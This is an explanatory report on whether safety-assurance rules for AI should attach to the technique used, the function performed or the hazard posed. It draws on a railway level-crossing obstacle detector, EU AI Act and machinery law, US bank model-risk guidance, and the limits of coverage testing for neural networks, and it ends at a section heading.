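# Should AI Assurance Requirements Attach to the Technique Used or the Function Performed?

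## What does it mean for a requirement to attach to a technique or to a function?

An assurance requirement is a rule saying what evidence must exist before anyone may rely on a system. Railways, aircraft makers and machine builders have worked under such rules for decades, and their software rules developed around programs that people wrote line by line. Those rules work badly for machine learning, in which engineers fit a system's behaviour to data. Regulators who want to cover machine learning have to choose what their requirements attach to. A technique-based requirement depends on how engineers built the system, such as whether they used machine learning. A function-based requirement depends on what the system is for, according to categories the rule-maker set in advance. A hazard-based requirement depends on an analysis of the harm a particular system could cause in its setting.

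### One crossing, three detectors

A level crossing is a place where a road crosses a railway at the same level. At some of them, an obstacle detector now checks that nobody and nothing is left between the barriers before a train comes through, a job that signallers used to do by eye or by camera. *On the safety design of radar based railway level crossing surveillance systems* (Addabbo, Fort and colleagues, 2016) analyses a design in which the signal for the train stays red by default. After the barriers close, the detector scans the area for up to seven seconds, and the signal turns green only if the detector finds no object.

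The function, meaning the job the system does for its users, is easy to state in general but takes care to define in detail. According to Rail Engineer's *Obstacle detection for level crossings*, a detector must notice a small child or someone who has fallen over, but ignore newspapers, cardboard boxes, falling snow and umbrellas nobody is holding. The supplier of one system for Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway infrastructure, had to detect a nine-year-old lying on the crossing. In L.B. Foster's *Level crossing obstable detection systems*, this became a requirement to detect any object 115 mm in size. These requirements don't specify how the detector should work, and railway engineers have considered buried wire loops, strain gauges, ultrasound, lasers, radar and cameras.

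Suppose that three teams build the part that decides whether the crossing is clear.

One team uses hand-written thresholds on a radar signal. The radar sends out radio waves and measures the power that comes back, and the program reports an obstacle if that power exceeds a threshold. Addabbo and colleagues show how a developer can set the threshold and predict what the radar will detect, using arithmetic that a reviewer can check step by step on paper. They allowed one false alarm a year, which over 5,000 working hours gave them a false-alarm probability of 2 in 10,000 and a threshold of 12 decibels. They then calculated that, in ideal conditions, the radar would detect an object with a radar cross-section (its apparent size to the radar) of at least 0.63 square metres, up to 25 metres away, 9,999 times in 10,000.

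Suppose a second team uses a rule engine. Sensors turn the scene into facts (an object a metre tall, warm, not moving, inside the barriers), and the engine applies rules to them. One rule says that a warm object of that height is probably a person, and another says that a person inside the barriers means no train may pass. This is symbolic AI, a system that draws conclusions by applying an inference procedure to explicit facts and rules. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls such methods "logic- and knowledge-based" and places them beside machine learning as a branch of AI. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that the agency separates reasoning engines from ordinary code, such as the radar program, because an engine makes its own inferences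 from the rules while ordinary code follows a path that a programmer wrote and can trace. An engine with a few hundred rules may combine them in ways that their author never considered.

The third team puts a neural network behind a camera. Its members collect pictures of crossings, label the people, animals and vehicles in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's parameters until its answers match the labels. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from an aviation, rail and car industry working group, says the basic contrast is that data determine the behaviour of a learned component, while instructions determine that of a classical one. As a result, such a system cannot detect objects that nobody labelled during training, as *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson,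 2026) points out. If the team never labelled cargo that had fallen off a lorry, the system would miss it.

Part of the proof that each team must provide should presumably be the same, because the dangerous failure is the same. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) defines that failure, for a detector on a freight train, as signalling "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. The failure puts a person on the track in the same danger whichever kind of software the detector uses.

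The rest of the evidence plausibly differs, because mistakes enter at different points. For the thresholds, a reviewer would want the signal calculation and the code. For the rule engine, the reviewer would also ask whether the rules omit cases or contradict one another. For the network, the training images become part of the evidence because, as Gleirscher and colleagues note, safety depends on the choice of training and validation data as well as the software.

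The line between old and new techniques is less clear than this suggests, though. Addabbo and colleagues first found that two of their radars met the strictest rail target for component failures. They then considered how an object too small to count as dangerous could hide a car by sitting between it and a radar. On worst-case assumptions, the chance of small objects hiding the car from both radars at once was about 1 in 10,000, and they needed a third radar to bring it near 1 in a million. The detector used no machine learning, yet it could miss a car without any component failing, a case that the standards they applied did not describe.

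### From severity to an integrity level

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a green signal while a car is on the crossing. Safety engineers have a standard procedure for determining what a developer must do about each hazard, and much of the argument about AI is about where in that procedure the technique should be taken into account.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe how to derive safety measures from the risks of a function failing. For each way the function could fail, an analyst assesses the risk using parameters from the safety standard. A table in the standard converts the parameter values into an integrity level, a grade of required rigour. A second table converts that level into safety measures for each step of development. Developers keep some freedom because different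 combinations of measures can satisfy the same level.

Rail and general industry use Safety Integrity Levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a system in continuous operation, Addabbo and colleagues put the SIL 4 limit at one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years of running a single crossing. Gleirscher and colleagues set their freight-train detector at SIL 3, which allows ten times as many dangerous failures, because a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. Aviation uses Development Assurance Levels (DAL), from A, the highest, to D, with E for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. Delseny and colleagues explain that aviation engineers analyse the function before they settle the architecture, and assign the level according to how severe the loss of the function would be, taking account of protections such as redundancy.

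So similar equipment can be certified to different safety integrity levels (SILs). The Japanese manufacturer IHI has supplied about 3,000 laser-based crossing detectors, and Rail Engineer's *Another candidate for safer level crossings* reports that they are certified to SIL 3, and to SIL 4 for the Italian market.

Adler and Klaes explain that the standards apply the failure rates only to random hardware faults, such as a part wearing out. Software does not wear out, but a bug gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur, which engineers call a systematic fault. For systematic faults, the level determines the measures, through tables of techniques in rail and lists of objectives in avionics, and nobody has to show how much any given measure reduces failures.

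By contrast, developers can measure a trained classifier's error rate, and it tends to be too high. Adler and Klaes give typical misclassification rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, whereas a SIL 4 function should fail only once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is called on. The classifier's rate is therefore between ten and ten thousand times too high. The comparison is a little unfair to machine learning, because the figures date from 2022 and describe a lone classifier rather than a complete detector, and because developers never had to produce such a number for the hand-written program. Gleirscher and colleagues do get a camera-based detector under the SIL 3 limit on paper. Their design has three modules with two channels each, and they recommend conventional image processing for one channel in each module. The result depends on the channels failing independently, which they propose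 to test statistically.

### Three decisions inside one rule

"What should the requirement attach to?" sounds like one question. A rule-maker in fact has three things to decide: scope (who is covered), stringency (how strict the demands are) and evidence (what proof the developer owes). Technique, function and hazard can each settle any of them. On the crossing, the nine possibilities look like this:

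| | By technique | By function | By hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Every detector with a learned component | Every device that clears a crossing for trains | Any device whose failure, on analysis, could put a train into an obstacle |
| **Stringency** | Learned detectors meet a higher grade than hand-written ones | All crossing detectors meet SIL 4 | The grade follows from traffic and train speeds at this crossing |
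| **Evidence** | Data records for the network, a consistency check for the rule engine | The same trial for everyone, such as finding a 115 mm object in fog | An argument covering each way this detector could miss an obstacle here |

A single regulator can base some parts of its requirements on technique and others on risk, so EASA could correctly be described as regulating by either. The scope of its proposed rules on trustworthy AI depends on technique. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems to follow. An airborne version of the neural-network detector would therefore be covered, while one with a rule engine would have to wait. In June 2026 EASA (2026) did release draft guidance that extends to symbolic AI, but it is not binding. Stringency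 depends on risk. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system, and that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. The evidence required depends on technique again, because EASA holds that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it.

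Scoping by technique also depends on how AI is defined, and definitions vary. Adler and Klaes reserve the term "AI" for software that nobody explicitly programmed and that is hard to interpret, which excludes an interpretable expert system. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, as it stood when they wrote, explicitly listed expert systems. Whether the rule-engine detector is covered therefore depends on which definition applies.

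### Two distinctions that are easy to lose

Function-based and hazard-based rules are easy to confuse, because neither need depend on how engineers built the system. They differ in who does the analysis, and when. Addabbo and colleagues start from SIL 4 because their system guards a railway level crossing. They don't do the analysis that would produce that level, which is how a function-based rule works in practice. Under a hazard-based rule, somebody would study the particular crossing, and a farm track over a slow freight line might be assigned a lower level than a road beside a school. Gleirscher and colleagues cite a research project along these lines, ATO-RISK, which proposed SIL 3 as the strictest level for obstacle detection on driverless trains and then worked out conditions under which a lower level might be enough.

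European rail law allows both approaches. Delseny and colleagues explain that an operator changing the railway can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparison with a similar existing system, or by an explicit risk analysis. The code of practice resembles a function-based rule, and the explicit analysis resembles a hazard-based one.

The distinction is not sharp, because a function category is usually an earlier hazard analysis, fixed so that the next applicant need not repeat it. Someone still has to define the category, and definitions can differ. The British supplier had to detect a 115 mm object, while Yan and Bengtsson report that draft Swedish regulations require a detector to find a human-sized one.

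The other distinction is between prescribing methods and stating objectives. A rule-maker can tell developers what to do ("review every line of code") or what to achieve ("show that the detector finds a child lying down"). Delseny and colleagues draw a closely related contrast between process-based certification, in which completing a predefined development process counts as the assurance, and property-based certification, in which the applicant demonstrates that the product has certain properties. The US Federal Aviation Administration has tried to reduce the properties to three: the intended functions are right, the implementation performs them correctly, and anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm.

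Whether a rule states an objective or prescribes a method is a separate question from whether it attaches to a technique, a function or a hazard. "Anyone who uses machine learning must show that the training data represent real operating conditions" is a technique-based rule that states an objective. "Every crossing detector must have two independent radars" is a function-based rule that prescribes a method. An engineer who complains that a standard is too prescriptive may not object to its naming machine learning.

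### The main positions

Supporters of technique-based requirements argue that a rule must name the technique, or evidence specific to that technique will be missed. They point to gaps in existing standards. Delseny and colleagues found that the main software standards for aircraft, cars and trains do not consider data collection or model training, and *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that deep learning still has no standard certification route on the railways.

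The case for function-based requirements is that people care about what a system does to them, not how it works. With a fixed list of uses, developers also know from the start which requirements they must meet, and the list does not go out of date when new techniques appear.

Advocates of hazard-based requirements think that neither the technique nor the category of use is enough to judge how dangerous a particular system is. Adler and Klaes propose that AI developers write an assurance case instead of following the measures prescribed for an integrity level. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers would defend their choice of measures in it.

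Others would use function or hazard to determine who is covered and how strict the requirements are, and technique only to determine what evidence the developer must provide.

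## Which laws name the technique, and which name the use?

The European Union's AI Act, which covers AI systems across most of the economy, names both the technique and the use. Software comes under the Act only if it counts as an AI system, which depends largely on how engineers built it. The maker's obligations then depend on what the system is for. Machinery law and American banking guidance combine technique and use differently, and lawyers have argued for about twenty years over whether laws should mention particular technologies at all.

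### From a list of techniques to a capacity to infer

The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, defined AI by a list of techniques. Under the text that member states discuss in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), an AI system was software that was developed with one or more of the techniques in Annex I and could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Annex I listed machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

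That third entry was so wide that it might have covered even the radar program, because its developers derived its threshold from a false-alarm probability. The neural network belongs under the first entry and the rule engine under the second, so the list might have covered all three crossing detectors. Lists also go out of date, which makes it awkward to define AI by naming its current techniques. The Commission's own reasons for the proposal, in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), describe AI as "a fast evolving family of technologies".

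The final Act of 2024 dropped the list. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the new definition, in Article 3(1), into seven elements, most of which exclude very few systems. Quantum computers count as machines, and so can biological systems. A program that needs a person to type in its input is autonomous enough, provided it produces the output by itself. A system "may" adapt after it goes into use but need not, so a neural network with parameters frozen before sale still counts. Nearly all exclusions depend on the requirement that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

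That phrase names no technique, but the European Commission's *Recital 12*, in the Act's preamble, lists two families of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that work from encoded knowledge. It excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The preamble therefore restores most of the old list, but not the statistical entry.

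Although its wording is neutral, Article 3(1) is mostly a technique-based test. The Commission's guidelines explain autonomy by how a system interacts with its surroundings, not by any choice of technique. But on inference, they stress the techniques used to build the system, and they read "infers how to generate outputs" as a description of the building phase. The reading of inference probably matters more in practice. A rule engine and a hand-written program could give the same answer to every input, so a regulator would have to look at how the developers made them to tell which one "infers".

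### What the Commission lets in and keeps out

The European Commission (2025) issued the guidelines in February 2025 and a formal version in July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

They include every main kind of machine learning, including learning from labelled data, unlabelled data or trial and error, as well as expert systems, inference engines and other symbolic methods. They exclude four kinds of system: those that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation, basic data processing such as a database query, classical heuristics (hand-written rules of thumb), and simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. On this reading, the radar detector would probably fall outside the Act, while the rule engine and the neural network would come within the definition.

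Some of the Commission's own examples sit uncomfortably close together:

| Counts as an AI system | Does not count |
|---|---|
| An early expert system that diagnoses patients from doctors' encoded knowledge | "Certain non-AI medical device expert systems" |
| Search and optimisation methods, as a logic-based approach | A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by hand-written rules |
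| A learned model that estimates energy consumption from weather forecasts and smart-meter data | A learned model that predicts satellite traffic in order to share out bandwidth |

The last pair is the most awkward, because both systems use machine learning to make a prediction. The Commission excludes the satellite system partly because it performs about as well as established methods. It also cites performance as the reason for excluding simple predictors that "technically" rely on machine learning. A developer could therefore build two systems the same way and have only one count as AI, depending on how much each improves on the old method. The Commission adds that long-established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing, though neither performance nor length of use appears in Article 3(1).

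Another objection is that the Commission explains the exclusions by the systems' limited capacity to "adjust autonomously their output", which is hard to reconcile with its view that adaptiveness is optional.

These details matter to companies using older statistical methods. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the bank needs to know whether its scorer is an AI system. The guidelines exclude systems that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The bank's lawyers could reasonably argue that this excludes the regression itself, or that it excludes only software that makes regressions run faster.

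The main advantage of a technique-based rule is that it should be easy to tell whether it applies. Developers lose that advantage if they must assess each system individually, as the Commission acknowledges they must in its guidelines, because no complete list of systems is possible. The Commission did have to draw a line somewhere, since any definition of AI must exclude simple software such as spreadsheets.

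### The definition is the gate, and use sets the tier

According to the Commission, the vast majority of systems that meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system face no requirements under the Act. Duties begin when a system falls into one of a few tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, and a limited set of systems with transparency obligations.

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when its use appears in Annex III, which lists uses such as remote biometric identification. The second is when the system is a product covered by listed EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Neither case depends on whether the developer used a neural network or an expert system. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, which regulates them by capability, according to the European Parliament's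 *AI Act* (2025).

In terms of the three decisions, the Act's scope depends on both technique and use, and its stringency depends on use. The Act also has a hazard-based element, since a provider whose system falls within a listed use can avoid the high-risk tier under certain conditions if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document that assessment before putting the system on the market, and must register the system.

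The European Union's ban on "nudification" software names a specific use. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the ban to providers who intend that use and to those who could foresee it but took no adequate precautions. The deciding factor is what the user gets out of the system, but the ban covers only AI systems, so a person who makes the same picture by hand in a conventional image editor is outside this ban.

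Because the Act covers the listed uses only when a product counts as AI, two products can do the same harm and only one of them comes under the law. The reason for accepting this is that the high-risk requirements deal with problems the legislators think AI brings: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. But a hand-written loan rule can also be biased, and the Act doesn't cover it, though other laws may.

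### What the 2026 changes did

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of an AI system. Its most visible effect was to delay the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products.

The delay came partly from missing standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared, on quality management. So for most of the high-risk requirements, legislators had decided who had to provide evidence before anyone had agreed what that evidence should look like.

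If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can generally go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For a learned system, this will presumably raise the question of whether retraining on new data counts as such a change.

The omnibus also clarified "safety component", the term on which the product route depends. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The preamble adds that the provider determines this purpose, and that software solely for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation doesn't have it. This part of the definition is a purely function-based test that the provider applies to itself. The preamble leans towards purpose, but the definition in the article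 also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. Software that speeds up a factory robot, for example, has no safety function because its purpose is throughput, yet it still seems to be a safety component if a fault could swing the arm into a worker.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only gained time. She is right that the gate did not change, but the omnibus did change which law machinery makers must comply with.

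### Machines that learn

The standards for machinery had the same gap as those for aircraft, cars and trains. According to Adler and Klaes, a company could hardly show that a warehouse robot complied with the EU's old Machinery Directive if the robot used a neural network to avoid workers. They warned that such robots might stay off the market even where they would make work safer.

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, names the technique. Part A of its Annex I lists the products that must go through the strictest assessment, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

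For most machinery, the manufacturer checks its own product and declares that it complies. For anything in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to assess products. The notified body may examine the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or verify each unit. Two devices that stop the same robot when a person comes near may need different assessments because one of them learned to recognise people. In the terms of the crossing table, function determines who is covered, since the component must ensure a safety function, and technique raises the stringency.

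Whether a frozen model counts is a harder question. Under the AI Act it plainly does, because adaptiveness is optional. "Self-evolving" could mean that the behaviour keeps changing after the machine is in use, which would exclude a network with fixed parameters. It could also mean that the behaviour evolved through training rather than being written out, which would include every learned model. The first reading would exclude most of the products that prompted the entry, since few manufacturers would let a safety function keep changing on a factory floor. Under the second, "self-evolving" would add nothing to the mention of machine learning. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body before assuming that freezing the model avoids the assessment.

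Until July 2026, a learned safety component in a machine was subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The omnibus moved machinery to the group of product laws to which most of the AI Act does not directly apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes this as giving priority to a sector-specific approach. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Between January 2027 and that date, notified bodies may have to assess learned safety components without the AI-specific requirements meant to guide them. The omnibus makes a similar arrangement for aviation.

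Symbolic AI faces lighter requirements. A rule engine that decides when to stop a robot is an AI system under the AI Act, but this entry in Part A doesn't apply to it because it doesn't use machine learning. Unless something else about the machine requires an outside assessment, the engine also seems to fall outside the high-risk tier, because the product route to that tier applies only when such an assessment is compulsory.

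### A banking rule that names AI to leave it out

American bank regulators were supervising models long before the current interest in AI. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition covered both a bond-pricing formula and a neural network, so bankers didn't need to decide whether a tool was AI to know whether the guidance applied.

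In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) narrows the definition of a model to "complex" methods and drops the word "mathematical". It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. An expert system that approves loans by applying a credit officer's encoded rules may therefore be an AI system in the EU but not a model in the US.

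A footnote then excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain covered. (Agentic AI means models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools.) This rule is also based on technique, but it excludes the techniques it names, whereas the drafters of the Machinery Regulation named machine learning to demand more of it.

Use matters a great deal under the guidance. A bank judges how material a model is from its purpose and exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects, and oversees more material models more closely. Technique affects the evidence used to validate a model. Validators may review the theory behind some models, but for others the agencies suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models as more practical.

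The carve-out is narrower than it sounds. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that generative and agentic tools remain subject to general risk-management expectations for banks, and that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. Still, the regulators withheld their most specific advice from the systems changing fastest. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction.

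One of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since filled part of the gap. Its framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) directly addresses generative and agentic systems, calling them "Super Intelligence", a term from an executive order of October 2026. The framework suggests grading risk by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

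That example is a good argument against the April definition, because the model guidance excludes deterministic rules with no financial theory behind them, regardless of how much money they can move.

### Should a law mention the technology at all?

Jonas Schuett, in "Defining the scope of AI regulations", argues that lawmakers shouldn't use the term "AI" to decide what a law covers. He says a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, workable in practice and flexible enough to last. He finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements, so he recommends that lawmakers instead define the main sources of the risks they want to reduce. A source might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as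 physically acting on the world.

Schuett objects to the umbrella term "AI", not to technique-based rules, as people sometimes assume. He keeps technique on the list wherever it is a real source of risk. The Commission's difficulties with heuristics and satellite bandwidth are good evidence for his objection.

His alternative also has a weakness, because the systems that narrower terms cover can change too. The term "reinforcement learning" once covered a fairly specialised group of systems, such as game-playing programs and robot controllers. Developers now routinely use the technique to train large language models, so a law that named it in order to regulate the first group would today also cover most of the leading chatbots. Lawmakers would also need to know the sources of risk in advance, which is hardest for the newest systems.

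Schuett's proposal is part of an older dispute about technology neutrality, the principle that laws should not favour or single out particular technologies. Writing about information technology in 2006, Bert-Jaap Koops showed that the term covers several aims. Some people want the law to regulate effects rather than the means of producing them. Others want it to avoid discriminating between competing products, or to stay useful as technology changes. A law can achieve one aim and fail at another. For instance, the Machinery Regulation discriminates between two person-detectors, but this may be justified if one is harder to check.

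Lyria Bennett Moses goes further and doubts that "technology" is a sensible target for regulation. New technology makes new kinds of conduct possible, and old rules may then cover too much or too little, or leave people uncertain. She sees the task as repairing the fit between the rules and the new conduct. Her account fairly describes what happened with machinery, where the standards assumed detailed programming without naming any technology they meant to exclude, so wording that looked neutral still had one technique built into it.

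In "Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality" (2007), Chris Reed questioned how readily legislators had embraced technology neutrality. The standard objection to the principle is that neutral wording can be vague. A drafter has to use general words to cover techniques not yet invented, and the people who must obey the law then can't tell what it requires of them. Koops treats this as a trade-off between making a law abstract enough to last and making it specific enough to give legal certainty.

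The AI Act's history fits his description closely. A developer could have checked the 2021 list in an afternoon, though the list was too broad and would have become outdated. The term "infers" should last longer, but the Commission needed a dozen pages to explain it, and much of the explanation consists of naming techniques.

A statute can ease the trade-off by using general words and leaving the techniques to a list that is easier to change. The omnibus does this for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. Its new Annex XIV classifies their competence partly by product and partly by technology, with separate codes for symbolic AI, for machine learning on images, text, sound or structured data, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies, including agentic AI. An organisation that knows medical devices but has never examined an image classifier can apply for the device code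 without the image code. The Commission can amend the codes by delegated act, without a new vote on the definition of AI.

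## What does machine learning change about the evidence for safety?

A separate competence code for image classifiers makes sense only if checking a classifier takes different skills from checking the rest of a medical device. Supporters of technique-based rules think it does. Their best argument is that the usual evidence for safe software depends on people having written down how the software behaves, which nobody does for a trained network.

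### From requirement to line of code

Conventional assurance starts with what the system must do. Engineers break that into smaller requirements until a programmer can implement each one in a few lines. They then check that every requirement traces to some code and every line of code traces back to a requirement. If a line traces to none, either somebody forgot a requirement or the line shouldn't be there. Reviewers check the code against the requirements, and testers write tests from them.

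This works well for the radar detector at the level crossing. "Report an obstacle if the returned power exceeds the threshold" becomes one comparison in the program, and a reviewer can point to it.

For the neural network, the top-level requirement (find anyone between the barriers) is just as clear, but engineers can't break it down. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, give the example of detecting a runway from the air. No text or model could describe every way a runway might look across all weather, lighting and sensor quirks. Engineers instead use millions of images, in the hope that these cover what the written requirement leaves out.

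Tracing also fails, because the trained network is a very long formula full of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to "a child lying down". An untraceable line in ordinary code is a warning, but this check can't single out a bad weight in a network because every weight is untraceable. A reviewer can read the short program that does the multiplying, find nothing wrong with it, and still not know whether the detector recognizes children.

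A neural network with frozen weights always gives the same answer to the same input, whether the answer is right or wrong, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Engineers have only statistical knowledge of its errors: they can estimate how often it errs on inputs like those they tested, but they can't list the inputs it will get wrong. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, according to which "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also treats the output of such systems as non-deterministic, which goes too far for a network with frozen weights.

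### Running every line

Testers of critical software also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program their tests have exercised. If tests written from the requirements never reach some code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. The simplest measure counts executed lines. A stricter one, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

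Coverage is informative for an ordinary program because different inputs can run different lines of code. The radar program has one branch for power above the threshold and another for power below it, so a test on an empty crossing never reaches the obstacle branch. A typical neural network has no such branches. For every artificial neuron, the program multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A picture of an empty crossing therefore runs the same lines in the same order as a picture of a child.

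Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% code coverage of a neural network. In the *DeepXplore* (2017) experiments, ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code for all fifteen networks tested, but ten images are too few to show that an image classifier is safe.

*DeepXplore* introduced a replacement called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The same ten inputs never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons, so the measure looked more demanding. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reached 100% neuron coverage with two inputs on a small network that reads handwritten digits, and the network still behaved incorrectly on other inputs.

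Researchers have since proposed many other measures, including four modelled on MC/DC that *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes. One of the leading measures, Neural Coverage, scores a set of tests by how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, use a small example to show that extra tests can lower the score, which makes it a poor measure of testing. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. To avoid this, the inventors counted only tests that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to about 10% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to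 stop.

Even a well-behaved measure might not track errors. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a range of coverage criteria on five language models. Inputs that made the models err added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that merely contained noise. The criteria apparently responded to novelty, whether or not the model got the answer wrong. They were better at recognising variety. Of 33 configurations, 26 tracked how varied the inputs were and 30 tracked the spread of categories. The study tested language models, not camera systems, but it suggests that a developer can use coverage to notice when tests are too alike, though an assessor can't take a high score as a sign that the tests have found the errors.

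Mathematical proof would avoid the need for coverage, and researchers have proved exact safety properties of a network for avoiding mid-air collisions. However, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, and that exact proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Somebody also has to state the property in mathematics, a difficulty that faster computers would not remove, and a property such as "no person between the barriers" has no definition in terms of pixels.

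### Missing data, new conditions and tampering

When training data take the place of a specification, any situation missing from the data is also missing from the specification. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative set of images may contain few of them. For example, a year of pictures from one crossing could include a hundred thousand cars and no fallen cyclists.

Conditions also change after training. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, address this for a driverless regional train by dividing "lack of robustness" into specific conditions, such as fog and heavy rain, and setting a requirement for each that an assessor can check. This is sensible, but it covers only conditions that somebody has thought of, and they acknowledge that researchers haven't settled how detailed the description of the operating environment must be.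 Bad weather affects ordinary detectors too, but an engineer can calculate what heavy rain does to a radar echo, while nobody can tell from a network's weights how rain will change its output.

Adversarial inputs have been altered, often very slightly, to make a network make a mistake. Vidot and colleagues describe one line of research that trains networks to resist such changes and another that checks whether they do. Coverage is currently little help with this checking. Ren and colleagues call it "largely a placebo" for revealing adversarial errors.

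If the old evidence doesn't work, a rule can require different evidence. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA memorandum, list what an aircraft maker might provide. This includes evidence that the data is representative, relevant, complete and accurate, that the model performs well on inputs it has not seen and withstands disturbances, and that the version installed on the aircraft matches the trained version. Someone following a standard for hand-written code would think of almost none of this, which is a good reason for a rule to mention machine learning. But the memorandum does not specify how much of this evidence would be enough. Research has not gone much further. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single certification method sufficient at all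 levels of criticality.

### How long a test would have to run

A regulator might prefer to test the finished detector without examining the network inside it. How long the test must run depends on the failure rate the developer wants to claim.

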